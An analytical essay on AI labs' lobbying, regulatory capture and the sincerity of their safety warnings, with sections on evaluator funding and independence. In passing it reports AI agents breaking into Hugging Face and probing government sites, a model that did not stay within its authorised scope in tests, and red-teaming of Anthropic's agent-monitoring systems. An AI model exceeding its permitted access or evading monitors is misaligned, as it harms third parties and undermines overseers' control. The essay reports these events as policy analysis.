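Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argues that technology companies in recent decades have been "remarkably unlikely" to lobby for regulation that shields them from competitors. He thinks they more often turn existing rules to their advantage. His evidence is thin, since a footnote cites only Lina Khan's article on how Amazon grew without running afoul of antitrust law. Facebook's requests for regulation, which ProMarket cites, are evidence against his claim, though the lobbying from 2022 to 2025 mostly supports it with respect to domestic rivals.

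Ball worries more about capture by other industries. Doctors, lawyers, teachers and media companies could lose income to AI, and a single powerful regulator would give them one place to press for restrictions. For example, they might demand that a licensed professional review any AI output that competes with professional work. Such a rule would protect incumbent professionals rather than AI labs. People who discuss AI and regulatory capture rarely consider this kind of capture, though it is closer to Stigler's original examples than anything OpenAI has proposed.

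Ball proposes that governments authorise several competing private bodies to certify frontier developers, to avoid having a single regulator. Certification would be voluntary, and a developer that met the higher standard of care would be protected from lawsuits over what its customers did with its models.

In 2025 the California state senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 813, which offered a similar bargain. Under the original bill, the state's attorney general would have approved private bodies to certify AI models, and certified developers would have had a defence against some claims for injury or damage. Fathom, a non-profit where Ball was a fellow, supported the bill.

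A voluntary certificate can't stop a rival from releasing a model. It could still favour large developers, because an uncertified start-up would face lawsuits from which its certified competitor was protected. But the more obvious danger is that developers would choose a lenient certifier and then use the certificate as a defence against lawsuits from people they had harmed. Ball proposes safeguards against lenient certification, and whether the public got better safety in return for giving up some rights to sue would depend on how well those safeguards worked. Amodei's plan of November 2026 offers developers no protection from lawsuits.

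### Political money

A company can ask for regulation in a hearing while its executives fund campaigns to defeat the politicians who write it. Leading the Future, a network of political action committees that opposes strict state AI laws, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its main backers included Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI president Greg Brockman, who gave as an individual. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act who was running for Congress. Meta set up its own committees to support friendly candidates in state elections.

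In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want AI safeguards. The gift was far smaller than the sums backing the other side.

The spending does little to support the claim about intent. If regulation protected the labs, Brockman would have had reason to fund candidates like Bores. His donations instead suggest that he expected strict state laws to hurt OpenAI more than help it, although he may also have thought they were bad for the country. Andreessen Horowitz has accused the labs of buying influence over AI policy, and it now spends heavily to influence that policy itself. One expert told Wei and colleagues that many elected officials had taken the firm's 2023 announcement of political donations as a sign that it opposed any regulation of general-purpose AI.

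Anthropic may have donated $20 million to Public First Action because it wants rules that hurt its competitors, or because it thinks AI is dangerous. The donations fit either motive, but the content of the laws Anthropic supports helps to distinguish them. The laws it had backed when it donated exempted small developers from their heavier duties.

### September 2026

On 2 September 2026, Altman called the Trump administration's review of OpenAI's forthcoming Astra model a "productive process", according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). Under the administration's framework, officials could have access to some advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The framework resembled the prior approval that Altman had called disastrous the year before, except that it was voluntary.

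A week later OpenAI asked for mandatory national safety rules, Reuters reported. These would bind OpenAI as well as its rivals, so the request was a real change from its position in 2025. The company's circumstances had also changed since the break-in at Hugging Face and the restrictions on Anthropic's models. A company in that position might want a law because it had learned something about the danger, because it wanted predictable treatment, or because it preferred helping to write the rules to leaving them to angry legislators.

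OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House accord of 29 September. President Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but nobody can enforce it, so it cannot exclude a competitor. It can still give Congress an excuse to wait, which is the danger Yew and Judge describe. Anthropic, at least, does not seem to have treated the accord as a substitute for law, since Amodei published a detailed plan for binding legislation two months later.

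### Exclusion or weak rules

| Proposal | OpenAI | Anthropic | Would it bind them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, 2024 | Opposed | Asked for changes, then gave qualified support | Yes |
| Ten-year ban on state AI laws, 2025 | Had asked for relief from state laws | Opposed | No, it would have freed them |
| SB 53, 2025 | Asked for federal or EU commitments to count as compliance | Supported | Yes, mostly to existing practice |
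| RAISE Act as signed, 2025 | Welcomed | Welcomed | Yes, mostly to existing practice |
| Mandatory federal rules, 2026 | Called for them in September | Proposed them in June and November | Yes |
| White House accord, 2026 | Signed | Signed | No |

From 2022 to 2025, the largest companies' actions fit an effort to keep rules weak much better than an effort to exclude rivals. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, and OpenAI also worked to soften the EU AI Act and asked for relief from state laws. The main evidence of an effort to exclude rivals is Altman's 2023 licensing proposal, which he abandoned within two years.

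Anthropic fits neither pattern consistently. It weakened SB 1047 and then gave it qualified support, backed a light law in SB 53, and in 2026 asked for much stricter rules that would apply to itself. Those rules could also hold back the next challenger, so regulatory capture remains a possible motive for Anthropic, though not for Meta. But it has repeatedly supported exemptions that reduce that advantage, which a company with this motive would be expected to oppose.

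None of this proves capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense, even the corrosive kind, because it does not show that the labs' requests caused the outcomes. The EU AI Act comes closest. OpenAI requested specific changes and the text then changed to match several of them, though Microsoft and Google had lobbied in the same direction.

A mandatory federal law would test the labs' intentions better than anything they have supported so far, because legislators would have to decide whether to exempt small developers, override state laws and limit developers' liability. A lab trying to exclude rivals would oppose the exemption for small developers, while one that wanted weak rules would accept it and focus on overriding state laws and limiting its own liability.

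## Whether the labs' warnings are a pretext

An executive who fights a safety bill may still fear what his company is building, so lobbying records cannot settle whether the labs' warnings are a pretext.

The fullest attempt to refute the claim comes from Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and supports a global pause in AI development. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, describes three stories that cynics tell. In one, labs call their products dangerous as a form of hype, since an AI that could kill everyone could surely handle office work. In another, they want to distract people from present harms such as plagiarism. The most popular is regulatory capture. Alexander calls all of them "clearly false", for these reasons:

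1. AI experts with no ties to big companies are just as concerned as those who have them.
2. Lab leaders were giving the same warnings before they had companies.
3. If the plots were real, they would be "incredibly dumb".

His reasons mostly concern honesty. The charge that the warnings are inflated is harder to answer, because people can sincerely fear something and still exaggerate it.

### Worried experts outside the labs

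Alexander relies on a survey by AI Impacts, a research group that has polled AI researchers since 2016. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the group emailed 19,874 addresses in December 2024, belonging to people who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals in 2023. About 10 percent replied, and 1,580 responses remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake. It published the results in September 2026.

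Respondents were asked how likely it was that advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10 percent and the mean was 18.3 percent. In the 2023 survey, the median was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Across three versions of the question, 51 percent of respondents put the risk at 10 percent or more. These estimates cover both extinction and futures in which people survive but permanently lose control.

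The low response rate leaves room for bias. When Katja Grace, who leads the survey, presented the 2023 results in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024), a commenter suspected that researchers who do not worry about AI had not opened the survey. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports significant steps to reduce and measure bias, but nobody can check the opinions of people who did not answer. If all of those people thought the risk was below 10 percent, the 760 or so respondents who put it higher in 2024 would be about 4 percent of the researchers AI Impacts contacted. That assumption is surely too pessimistic, but people who choose to take part can differ greatly from those who don't. At a public event at Harvard, where the audience had chosen to attend, the mean answer to a similar question was 50.5 percent before the event began.

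Still, 760 published researchers, most of them probably academics with nothing to sell, are enough to show that the worry is not confined to people who profit from it. The survey does not establish Alexander's stronger claim that people inside the labs are no more likely than outsiders to raise the alarm. The labs publish less and less in the venues AI Impacts drew on, so the survey probably under-represents their staff.

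He also writes that neither Geoffrey Hinton nor Yoshua Bengio, two of the three researchers who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning, was affiliated with a major AI company. That is right about Bengio, but Hinton worked for Google until he resigned in 2023 to warn about AI. Asked in September 2026 about a 10 percent chance that AI kills everyone within a decade, Hinton said it "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate" but added that nobody knows how to estimate it, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

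Hinton's answer helps with the question of whether the labs inflate the risk. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that, that same month, Evan Hubinger, who works on aligning AI systems with human values at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent. Forecasters in an earlier Forecasting Research Institute tournament estimated about 3 percent for the whole century, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. Hubinger's estimate is much higher than theirs, but some independent scientists would accept one that high.

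The survey gives less support to the labs' priorities and remedies. Eighty-three percent of respondents thought that AI making it easier to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, but only 46 percent thought so of powerful AI with badly set goals. In a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, which Portfolio also cites, 3 percent named existential risk as their main concern. Researchers can also take extinction seriously without wanting the slowdown that Amodei proposes. When AI Impacts asked which pace of development would make respondents most optimistic, 34 percent chose a faster pace, 34 percent a slower one and 29 percent the current one.

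In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2026) responds to Alexander's fears by distinguishing AI safety from AI doom, which he considers unlikely. Even if he is right, the people who expect doom could be honestly mistaken.

### Warnings older than the companies

On 27 October 2013 Dario Amodei discussed the strategy of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of superhuman AI, with its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and others. The record runs to 62 pages. Alexander points out that Amodei did not then work in technology, and that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed yet.

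Philip Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* calls extinction a story that the AI industry has imposed. The industry has certainly spread the story, but the best answer to Ball is that Amodei was discussing the idea with independent campaigners years before he could make money from it, so it seems to have travelled from them into the labs.

In 2017 Amodei, then an OpenAI employee, told the podcast 80,000 Hours that he feared an arms race in which companies would neglect safety, and that he hoped they could be made to work together. That year he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, as OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser. Hedley suggested a coalition of labs that would eventually coordinate with an international body like NATO. He later told the New Yorker, in a passage Alexander quotes, that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, did not understand how this would help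 the company beat its competitors and kept asking how it could raise more money and win.

If Hedley remembers correctly, the person at OpenAI most interested in winning saw no commercial advantage in a coalition. That makes it harder to argue that Amodei's 2026 call for coordinated pacing was a business plan presented as a safety measure. However, the value of such a plan has changed since 2017, when OpenAI was a small research group with little revenue to protect. By 2026, Anthropic had a lead and shareholders. Amodei may have kept the same belief but gained more reasons to act on it.

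The evidence that Altman's warnings are sincere is thinner. In 2023 Senator Blumenthal quoted to him a remark about the threat from superhuman machine intelligence, which Altman had written in a February 2015 blog post while running the start-up investor Y Combinator. He therefore did not invent the danger to defend ChatGPT, but he co-founded OpenAI to build the technology only months after the post, in December 2015. His later reversals on licensing concerned the remedy, so they are weak evidence that he has stopped believing in the risk.

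### People who gave up money

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to disparage it, even though refusing could have cost him $2 million in equity. Paul Christiano, who had worked on safety with Amodei at OpenAI, left in 2021 to found a non-profit. In September 2026 he saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026).

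The most useful witness on whether the warnings are a pretext is Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic that month, probably giving up millions of dollars in equity. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. Coxon wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." He wrote that executives choose their words in the press "to sound sensible", but that he had heard the same people express fear in private.

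If Coxon is right, the public warnings are milder than what executives say among themselves, so they are not a pretext. But he is one former employee who wants development to stop, so he has reason to stress the fear. *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom* (Wilcox, 2026) adds that his warning looked spontaneous until reporters learned that a communications firm was seeking interviews for him. That shows he wanted attention, but Anthropic had little to gain from an accusation that it was "gambling with our lives".

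Coxon also wrote that people at Anthropic understood the stakes but were locked in a race, while many at OpenAI had "not deeply internalized" them. His testimony is therefore good evidence of sincerity at Anthropic but rather weak evidence of it at OpenAI.

In July 2026, more than 1,200 lab employees signed a letter asking Washington to help build the tools for a slowdown. Signing was a much smaller sacrifice than resigning. Many lab employees own shares, and signing probably carried little risk at a company whose chief executive was saying similar things. But the signatories included people at Meta, which had fought safety legislation and had nothing obvious to gain from public fear of its own technology. A few executives running a plot could not easily have recruited them. The letter doesn't rule out that the executives were cynical while their staff believed the warnings.

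### Pauses, postponements and relaxed pledges

OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models in September 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI's spokeswoman mentioned the pause when reporters asked what the company gained from its warnings. OpenAI also postponed the release of a more powerful model, according to Yeni Akit's *Uzmanlardan korkutan uyarı*, a Turkish news report. Reuters identified the model as GPT-6.1 Astra and reported that in internal tests it had not reliably stayed within the scope OpenAI had authorised.

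Both decisions slowed OpenAI in a close race, but they came after its agents had broken into Hugging Face and probed government websites, when any company would have feared lawsuits and angry officials. A pause that follows an accident is weaker evidence of conviction than one a company chooses when nothing has gone wrong.

Postponing a release also sets a lab back less than it appears to, because the lab can keep using the model internally to build the next one. *We Did Warn You*, a satirical post by the blogger therandomarchivist, cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic already had substantially more powerful models than the public could use. Pausing training sets a lab back more, since it delays future models as well. The post also cites the Washington Post, which found little evidence in October that executives' calls to slow down had led to an industry-wide slowdown.

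Anthropic's conduct was mixed too. Mowshowitz notes in *AI #194* that it released Claude Fable 5.2 in November, two months after Amodei had called for pacing. At the end of the month Amodei announced a delay to the next model. In February the company had split its safety commitments into two columns, one for practices it would give up unilaterally and one for practices it thought the whole industry should avoid but would not give up alone. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic ramp up AI warnings as competition heats up* adds that Anthropic's June proposal to suspend frontier development applied only if no competitor took advantage of the pause. Few people expected that condition to be met soon, and until it was, the proposal did not commit Anthropic to suspending anything.

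Critics reasonably ask why anyone who believed in a 10 percent chance of extinction would keep building. Alexander answers, in a later argument with campaigners who want worried labs to stop unilaterally, that a global pause is the best plan but probably won't happen, and that if the race continues, it is better for companies that take the danger seriously to be in it. Mowshowitz, in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, objects that people need an extremely good reason to go on building something that might kill everyone. Geoffrey Irving, an AI researcher whom Yeni Akit cites, says that the labs could simply stop, and that they dodge responsibility by calling the race a coordination problem.

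An executive can be frightened of AI and still conclude that leaving the race would make things worse, although that is also the most profitable conclusion. Whether or not it is right, the fact that a lab keeps building AI is therefore weaker evidence that its leaders don't believe their own warnings.

### Selling shares in a dangerous product

In June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both published papers raising the possibility of a global slowdown in AI development. Within the same two weeks, both released new flagship models and filed to go public, as Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*. Gary Marcus, who had vouched for Altman's sincerity in 2023, told reporters that the talk of a slowdown came across as "pre-IPO marketing" meant to address a public backlash against AI.

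Anthropic raised $81.3 billion by selling shares, which began trading on 19 November, and its prospectus warned investors about existential risks to humanity (Direct Message News, *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”*, 2026). Securities law requires companies to disclose what could go wrong, and a company that leaves out a risk can face lawsuits, so lawyers tend to list everything. The warning is therefore poor evidence either that Anthropic sincerely fears these risks or that it is using them to promote itself.

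Harrison Rolfes, an analyst cited in Báo Quảng Ninh's *Anthropic, OpenAI cảnh báo rủi ro AI*, thinks that calls for caution can win over investors and that a reputation for safety gives large companies an edge over smaller rivals. This is plausible, particularly when they sell to banks and governments. But the first-day rise in Anthropic's share price reflects everything investors liked about the company, including its revenue, so it doesn't show how much the warnings contributed. The listing also cannot explain why Amodei was discussing the danger in 2013. It could explain why the warnings grew louder in 2026, but so could the attack on Hugging Face.

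Alexander's remaining point, that the plot would be stupid, deserves only moderate weight. The warnings did bring trouble. Officials restricted Anthropic's models in June, and by September President Trump was calling talk of risks to humanity a "hoax" designed to help China. If the aim was a federal law that shut out rivals, more than three years of warnings had not produced one. But companies often pursue bad plans, and the charge that the warnings are hype doesn't depend on a law. It requires only impressed customers and investors, and Anthropic had plenty of both.

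### Sincere people with something to gain

Even if Amodei's warnings are sincere, he still has to choose between safety rules, and he would judge them with the knowledge and habits of someone who runs a closed lab. He might think that testing before release matters most because Anthropic does it well, or that open weights are reckless because Anthropic doesn't publish any. Kokotajlo told reporters that senior people at the labs see themselves as the good side and believe that things would be worse if they stopped. Someone who believes that could honestly favour rules that keep his company ahead.

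A regulator can adopt the labs' outlook without being corrupt. De, Lima and Zou (2026), in *What is Safety?*, analysed the public safety documents of leading generative AI companies and concluded that the way companies talk about safety strengthens their own legitimacy. This could lead to what James Kwak calls cultural capture. An official who learned the subject from lab researchers, for example, might concentrate on the dangers that labs already test for and neglect others. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, complains that talk of extinction pushes aside risks that exist today, such as AI in weapons that are already killing people, a complaint that would apply even if every executive were sincere.

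Conrad Stosz, a former head of the US government's AI testing centre, says that AI companies want to write their own audit criteria and choose their own evaluators instead of asking for more government oversight. He overstates this in Anthropic's case, since Amodei had asked in June for the government to have the power to block releases. But Mowshowitz reports in *AI #191* that Anthropic had privately circulated a draft bill in Congress that was similar to another proposal, the FRONTIER Act, but weaker. Someone who sincerely wants regulation could prefer the weaker bill because he thought it was workable or more likely to pass. He could also find that easier to believe because the bill required less of him.

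### Evidence that would tell the motives apart

Most of the evidence in this dispute fits several motives equally well. The useful evidence is behavior that would probably differ depending on whether an executive was cynical, sincere but self-interested, or disinterested.

| Observation | Pretext | Self-serving sincerity | Disinterested concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| What executives say in private | Calmer than their public warnings | As worried as in public | As worried as in public |
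| A sound safety rule that costs their lab more than its rivals | They oppose it | They find honest reasons to prefer another rule | They support it |
| Good evidence that the danger is smaller than they thought | They keep warning as long as it pays | They accept it slowly | They lower their estimates and ask for less |
| A danger that appears just before a profitable launch | They launch and advertise the danger | They persuade themselves that the safeguards are good enough | They delay, even if nobody outside knows |

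Private statements are the clearest test of whether the labs' warnings are a pretext. The 2013 discussion, Hedley's recollections and Coxon's account all suggest that Amodei's are not. There is much less evidence of this kind about Altman.

Private statements cannot show whether an executive's sincere worry is self-serving or disinterested, because the executive would be worried in either case. The rules that executives support are more informative. The provisions on liability and state law in Amodei's November plan look disinterested, while the draft bill that Anthropic circulated privately looks less so. A better test would be a rule that hurt the leader most. For example, if Congress proposed to make only the leading lab wait 90 days before using a new model for research, and Anthropic held the lead, its response would be better evidence than another essay.

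Nobody has yet been able to see how the labs respond to reassuring evidence, because the evidence of danger grew during 2026. Internal documents might be more conclusive. A memo that ranked versions of a bill by how badly they would hurt competitors, and then discussed which risks to emphasise, would be strong evidence of pretext. Altman's 2022 email about discouraging new competitors, which came out in a lawsuit, shows that such records can surface years later.

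## How suspicion of the labs reached independent advocates

Few people see a lab's internal memos, so most listeners judge a warning partly by who gives it. This was a problem for Yoshua Bengio, who testified to the Senate alongside Dario Amodei in 2023 and asked for stricter rules than the lab executives did. A senator who thought Amodei wanted rules that would protect his company from competition had some reason to wonder about Bengio's motives too. Giving Bengio's testimony less weight for that reason would be a credibility spillover.

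### How a little doubt weakens a warning

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20 percent chance that advanced AI is seriously dangerous. If it is, she expects any well-informed speaker to warn about it 90 percent of the time. If it isn't, she expects a lab to warn 60 percent of the time anyway, because warnings might bring it attention or favorable regulation, and an independent researcher to warn only 10 percent of the time.

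If *f* is the speaker's false-alarm rate, Bayes' rule gives her belief in the danger after she hears the warning:

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × *f*)

A lab's warning raises her belief from 20 to 27 percent, and an independent advocate's raises it to 69 percent. If she thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the advocate is a proxy for a lab and would warn as readily as one, his false-alarm rate becomes 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 35 percent, and his warning raises her belief only to 39 percent.

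| Chance that the speaker is a proxy | False-alarm rate | Belief after the warning |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 69% |
| 10% | 15% | 60% |
| 25% | 22.5% | 50% |
| 50% | 35% | 39% |
| 100% | 60% | 27% |

Early doubts reduce a listener's belief the most. It falls 19 points when her suspicion of the speaker rises from zero to 25 percent, but only 12 more when it rises from 50 percent to certainty. An accuser can therefore damage an advocate's credibility without proving that the advocate works for the labs, as long as the charge seems possible.

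The warning also makes the listener more suspicious of the speaker. She started out thinking that AI was probably safe, and if AI is safe, proxies warn far more often than honest researchers do. The warning should therefore raise her estimate that the speaker is a proxy from 50 to 72 percent. This means a sceptic is more likely to suspect an independent advocate of speaking for a lab if the advocate warns than if the advocate keeps quiet.

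Real listeners don't calculate like this, and an advocate can be partly influenced by a lab without being its proxy. Discounting a warning isn't necessarily a mistake. If the listener had good grounds for her 50 percent, 39 percent is the right answer.

### Ties that invite suspicion

On 30 May 2023, two weeks after Altman's Senate testimony, the non-profit Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement calling for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis signed it, and so did Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and many other academics.

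The statement's long list of signatories showed that the worry was widespread. The list included both professors and chief executives, which made it easy to treat them as one party. Marc Andreessen published his essay about Baptists and bootleggers a week after the statement. But the statement did not mention licences, thresholds or a new agency, so professors who signed it were not endorsing any rule that could help a lab.

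Independent advocates and executives sometimes asked for similar rules. Marcus and Bengio supported some form of licensing in 2023, as Altman did. This agreement is weak evidence of coordination, because anyone who thinks a product might be very dangerous will probably want someone to test it before release.

The financial ties are more substantial. Much of the money for independent work on AI risk has come from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker that Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, founded and financed. Moskovitz also invested in Anthropic. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* cites Forbes reporting that the couple moved their Anthropic stake into a non-profit vehicle in early 2025. Forbes valued the stake at $500 million that November, and later put it at no more than 0.8 percent of the company.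 At Anthropic's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion, 0.8 percent would be worth $7.7 billion.

Moskovitz replied that all the shares were in the foundation and brought him no personal benefit. This is a good answer to the charge of greed, but it is less reassuring about the groups that depend on his philanthropy. The foundation can make more grants when Anthropic does well, so a grantee might hesitate to attack the company. Nobody has produced an example of this happening.

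Coefficient Giving also funds organisations that people on every side of this dispute rely on, including Epoch AI. Epoch's *Funders* lists five grants from Coefficient Giving since March 2025 totalling $34.6 million, including $22.7 million in October 2026. Epoch's estimates of training compute are the best available evidence on how many companies a threshold would cover.

People also move between the labs and the non-profits. METR began as a team at the Alignment Research Center, which Paul Christiano founded after leaving OpenAI. Holden Karnofsky moved from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic. The head of the Centre for Effective Altruism has served on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to have significant control over the company. Many of the people and donors in AI safety come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited money.

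Someone who leaves a lab for a non-profit usually gives up money, as Daniel Kokotajlo was prepared to do, and so has a strong claim to be sincere. But someone at a non-profit who hopes to join a lab has a reason not to annoy a future employer. This is the "revolving door" that Dal Bó describes, and it can influence people who never make the move.

The tie critics mention most is Karnofsky's marriage to Daniela Amodei. He also shared a house with Dario Amodei and Christiano while both were advising Open Philanthropy.

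Hot Air (2026) concludes from such ties that the AI safety movement is "a creature of Amodei and his associates". It is closer to the truth that Anthropic came out of the movement, since the safety organisation whose strategy Amodei discussed in 2013 is older than Anthropic.

That answers the charge of a plot, but friends who worked out their views together may all be honest and still all be wrong, so 20 warnings from them are much weaker evidence than 20 warnings from people who had never met. The AI Impacts survey is more useful because it reached more than a thousand published researchers, most of whom probably had no connection to this circle.

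### The congressional fellows

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding AI fellows in Washington through a non-profit called Horizon. Senators Blumenthal and Hawley had already proposed a framework that would require licences for companies working on advanced AI. Deborah Raji, a researcher who studies how to hold AI developers accountable, worried that the fellows would push for licensing and so lock in the advantages of the companies that already dominated the industry. "There will only be a subset of companies positioned to accommodate a licensing regime," she told Politico.

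Raji was worried about effects, which could occur even if every fellow was sincere. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, stressed in response his organisation's separation from Horizon. That separation is relevant to who chose the fellows, but a fellow might still know where the money came from and hope for more of it.

A longer press account from the same period, *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, described hundreds of millions of dollars going to think tanks and to programmes that placed staff in congressional offices and federal agencies. It quoted a biosecurity researcher who called this "an epic infiltration" and who stayed anonymous for fear of reprisals from funders linked to effective altruism. That fear is some evidence that the funders had power over people in the field, though one anonymous source is not enough to show how many others shared it.

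In 2024 Senator Ted Cruz wrote to federal agencies about staff on loan from outside organisations. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* quotes him as saying that these fellows were shaping policy to benefit their organisations' funders. He accused large AI companies of "advancing their own anti-competitive agenda" from inside the Biden administration.

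Cruz did not show that the labs had influenced the fellows. Moskovitz, whom he named, had financed the foundation and had a stake in Anthropic, but he did not run an AI company. Cruz needed to show that the labs wanted something, that the funders passed this on to the fellows, and that the fellows acted on it. The Examiner itself cautions that officials' ties to a think tank do not mean that its donors dictated their opinions.

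Later events fit badly with Cruz's theory that the advocates were agents of the labs. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, which the Center for AI Safety's sister organisation sponsored. By the time Altman testified before Cruz's committee in 2025, OpenAI had come to share the senator's view of regulation rather than the advocates'.

### The evaluators

Critics have aimed the accusation at researchers' findings as well as their policies. In November 2025, Yann LeCun accused companies like Anthropic of using questionable studies to stoke fear, according to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*. If people don't trust a lab's own studies, an obvious remedy is to let outsiders check, as Amodei promised to do in September 2026.

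Within days the writer Kevin Bass had argued on X that the outsiders were compromised too. Protos, which had not checked his claims, reported that the post had nearly 5 million views. Bass's theory runs as follows:

1. Anthropic's warnings of doom push up the value of its shares.
2. Moskovitz's charitable money grows as well, because it includes some of those shares.
3. Two organisations that he finances, Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving, support METR.
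4. METR then publishes favourable reviews of Anthropic's safety.

Moskovitz accepts that his foundation holds Anthropic shares. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said the shares had not literally gone to his organisation. The remaining claim is that Moskovitz's money supports METR. The American Conservative also made this claim, writing that Open Philanthropy partly funds the evaluator.

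METR does not name Open Philanthropy, Coefficient Giving or Good Ventures among its supporters. It names supporters including the Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and Britain's AI Security Institute. But the list ends with "many others", and it includes pooled funds whose original donors METR does not identify. In 2022 Open Philanthropy recommended about $1.5 million in grants to the Alignment Research Center, which then housed the team that became METR. The magazine's claim therefore has a basis in METR's history, but METR's disclosures don't show whether the funding continues.

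Another mistake concerns the size of METR's budget. Protos reported that METR had annualised funding commitments of $142 million. According to METR's *Updates*, it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Doubling that figure assumes that donors will pledge as much again in the next six months, and it counts pledges that may cover several years as annual income.

The Bull Moose Project, a conservative campaign group, went further than Bass, describing effective altruist groups working on AI safety as "backed by Anthropic". That would be false of METR, which says it has never accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations from employees of frontier labs. The Bull Moose Project also cites $40 billion in pledges by Anthropic's founders, but money promised for the future cannot explain what advocates were arguing in 2023.

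Bass's last claim is easier to test, because METR publishes its reviews. In March 2026 it reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. METR and a researcher from another non-profit carried out a similar exercise at OpenAI in October and also found several. METR later questioned the methods behind one of Anthropic's risk reports but agreed that the risk was low. A captured evaluator might do the same, but so would an honest one if the risk was low. The vulnerability reports are better evidence of METR's independence, although they also helped Anthropic and OpenAI fix their systems.

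Anthropic and Accenture made an evaluation deal in September, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of work, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). The American Conservative wrongly said that Anthropic would pay Accenture $1 billion under the deal. Anthropic will pay for Accenture's evaluations directly, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, but neither company has put a price on them.

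Correcting the figure doesn't make Accenture independent. In December 2025 Anthropic had announced a commercial partnership with the firm, including a joint investment in a centre inside Accenture to design products that use its Claude models. On the day of the evaluation deal, more than 100 AI researchers, including Hinton, published a letter saying that independent evaluators should have no "other significant commercial business" with the labs and accept no payment that depends on their findings. Accenture seems to fail the first condition. Anthropic said that in the long run the money should come from pooled or government sources.

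METR's funding raises fewer concerns, but it depends on the labs for access. It said early on that its work on GPT-4 and Claude should not be regarded as an audit, because it had worked under non-disclosure agreements and had no right to publish its findings. The terms have since improved. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported in October 2026 that six METR employees had received company hardware, office space and access to internal tools. METR can publish its assessments without Anthropic's approval, apart from limited redactions for matters such as customer data and model architecture. Anthropic could still end the arrangement, because no law requires it.

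OpenAI's terms are more restrictive. On 16 November it signed agreements with four evaluators, including METR and the non-profit Apollo Research. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that their access fell short of what Altman had promised in September. Apollo said OpenAI could ask it to remove confidential information, but could not ask it to remove a finding simply for being unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

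Employees may also hesitate to talk. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that OpenAI had fired three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were really fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that his former colleagues were afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this account. If he is right, even an honest evaluator could hear only what the lab was comfortable sharing.

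OpenAI's choice of METR counts against the view that METR acts on Anthropic's behalf. A company preparing to compete with Anthropic for investors would be foolish to give a group working for Anthropic access to its own internal systems.

### Accusations and measured losses

The accusations were prominent, but it is hard to tell how much they affected trust. One post's 5 million views don't show how many people it persuaded, and many of those who shared it presumably disliked the labs already. Cruz's letters show that one powerful senator distrusted the fellows, but he also opposed heavy regulation and might have discounted their advice whoever paid them.

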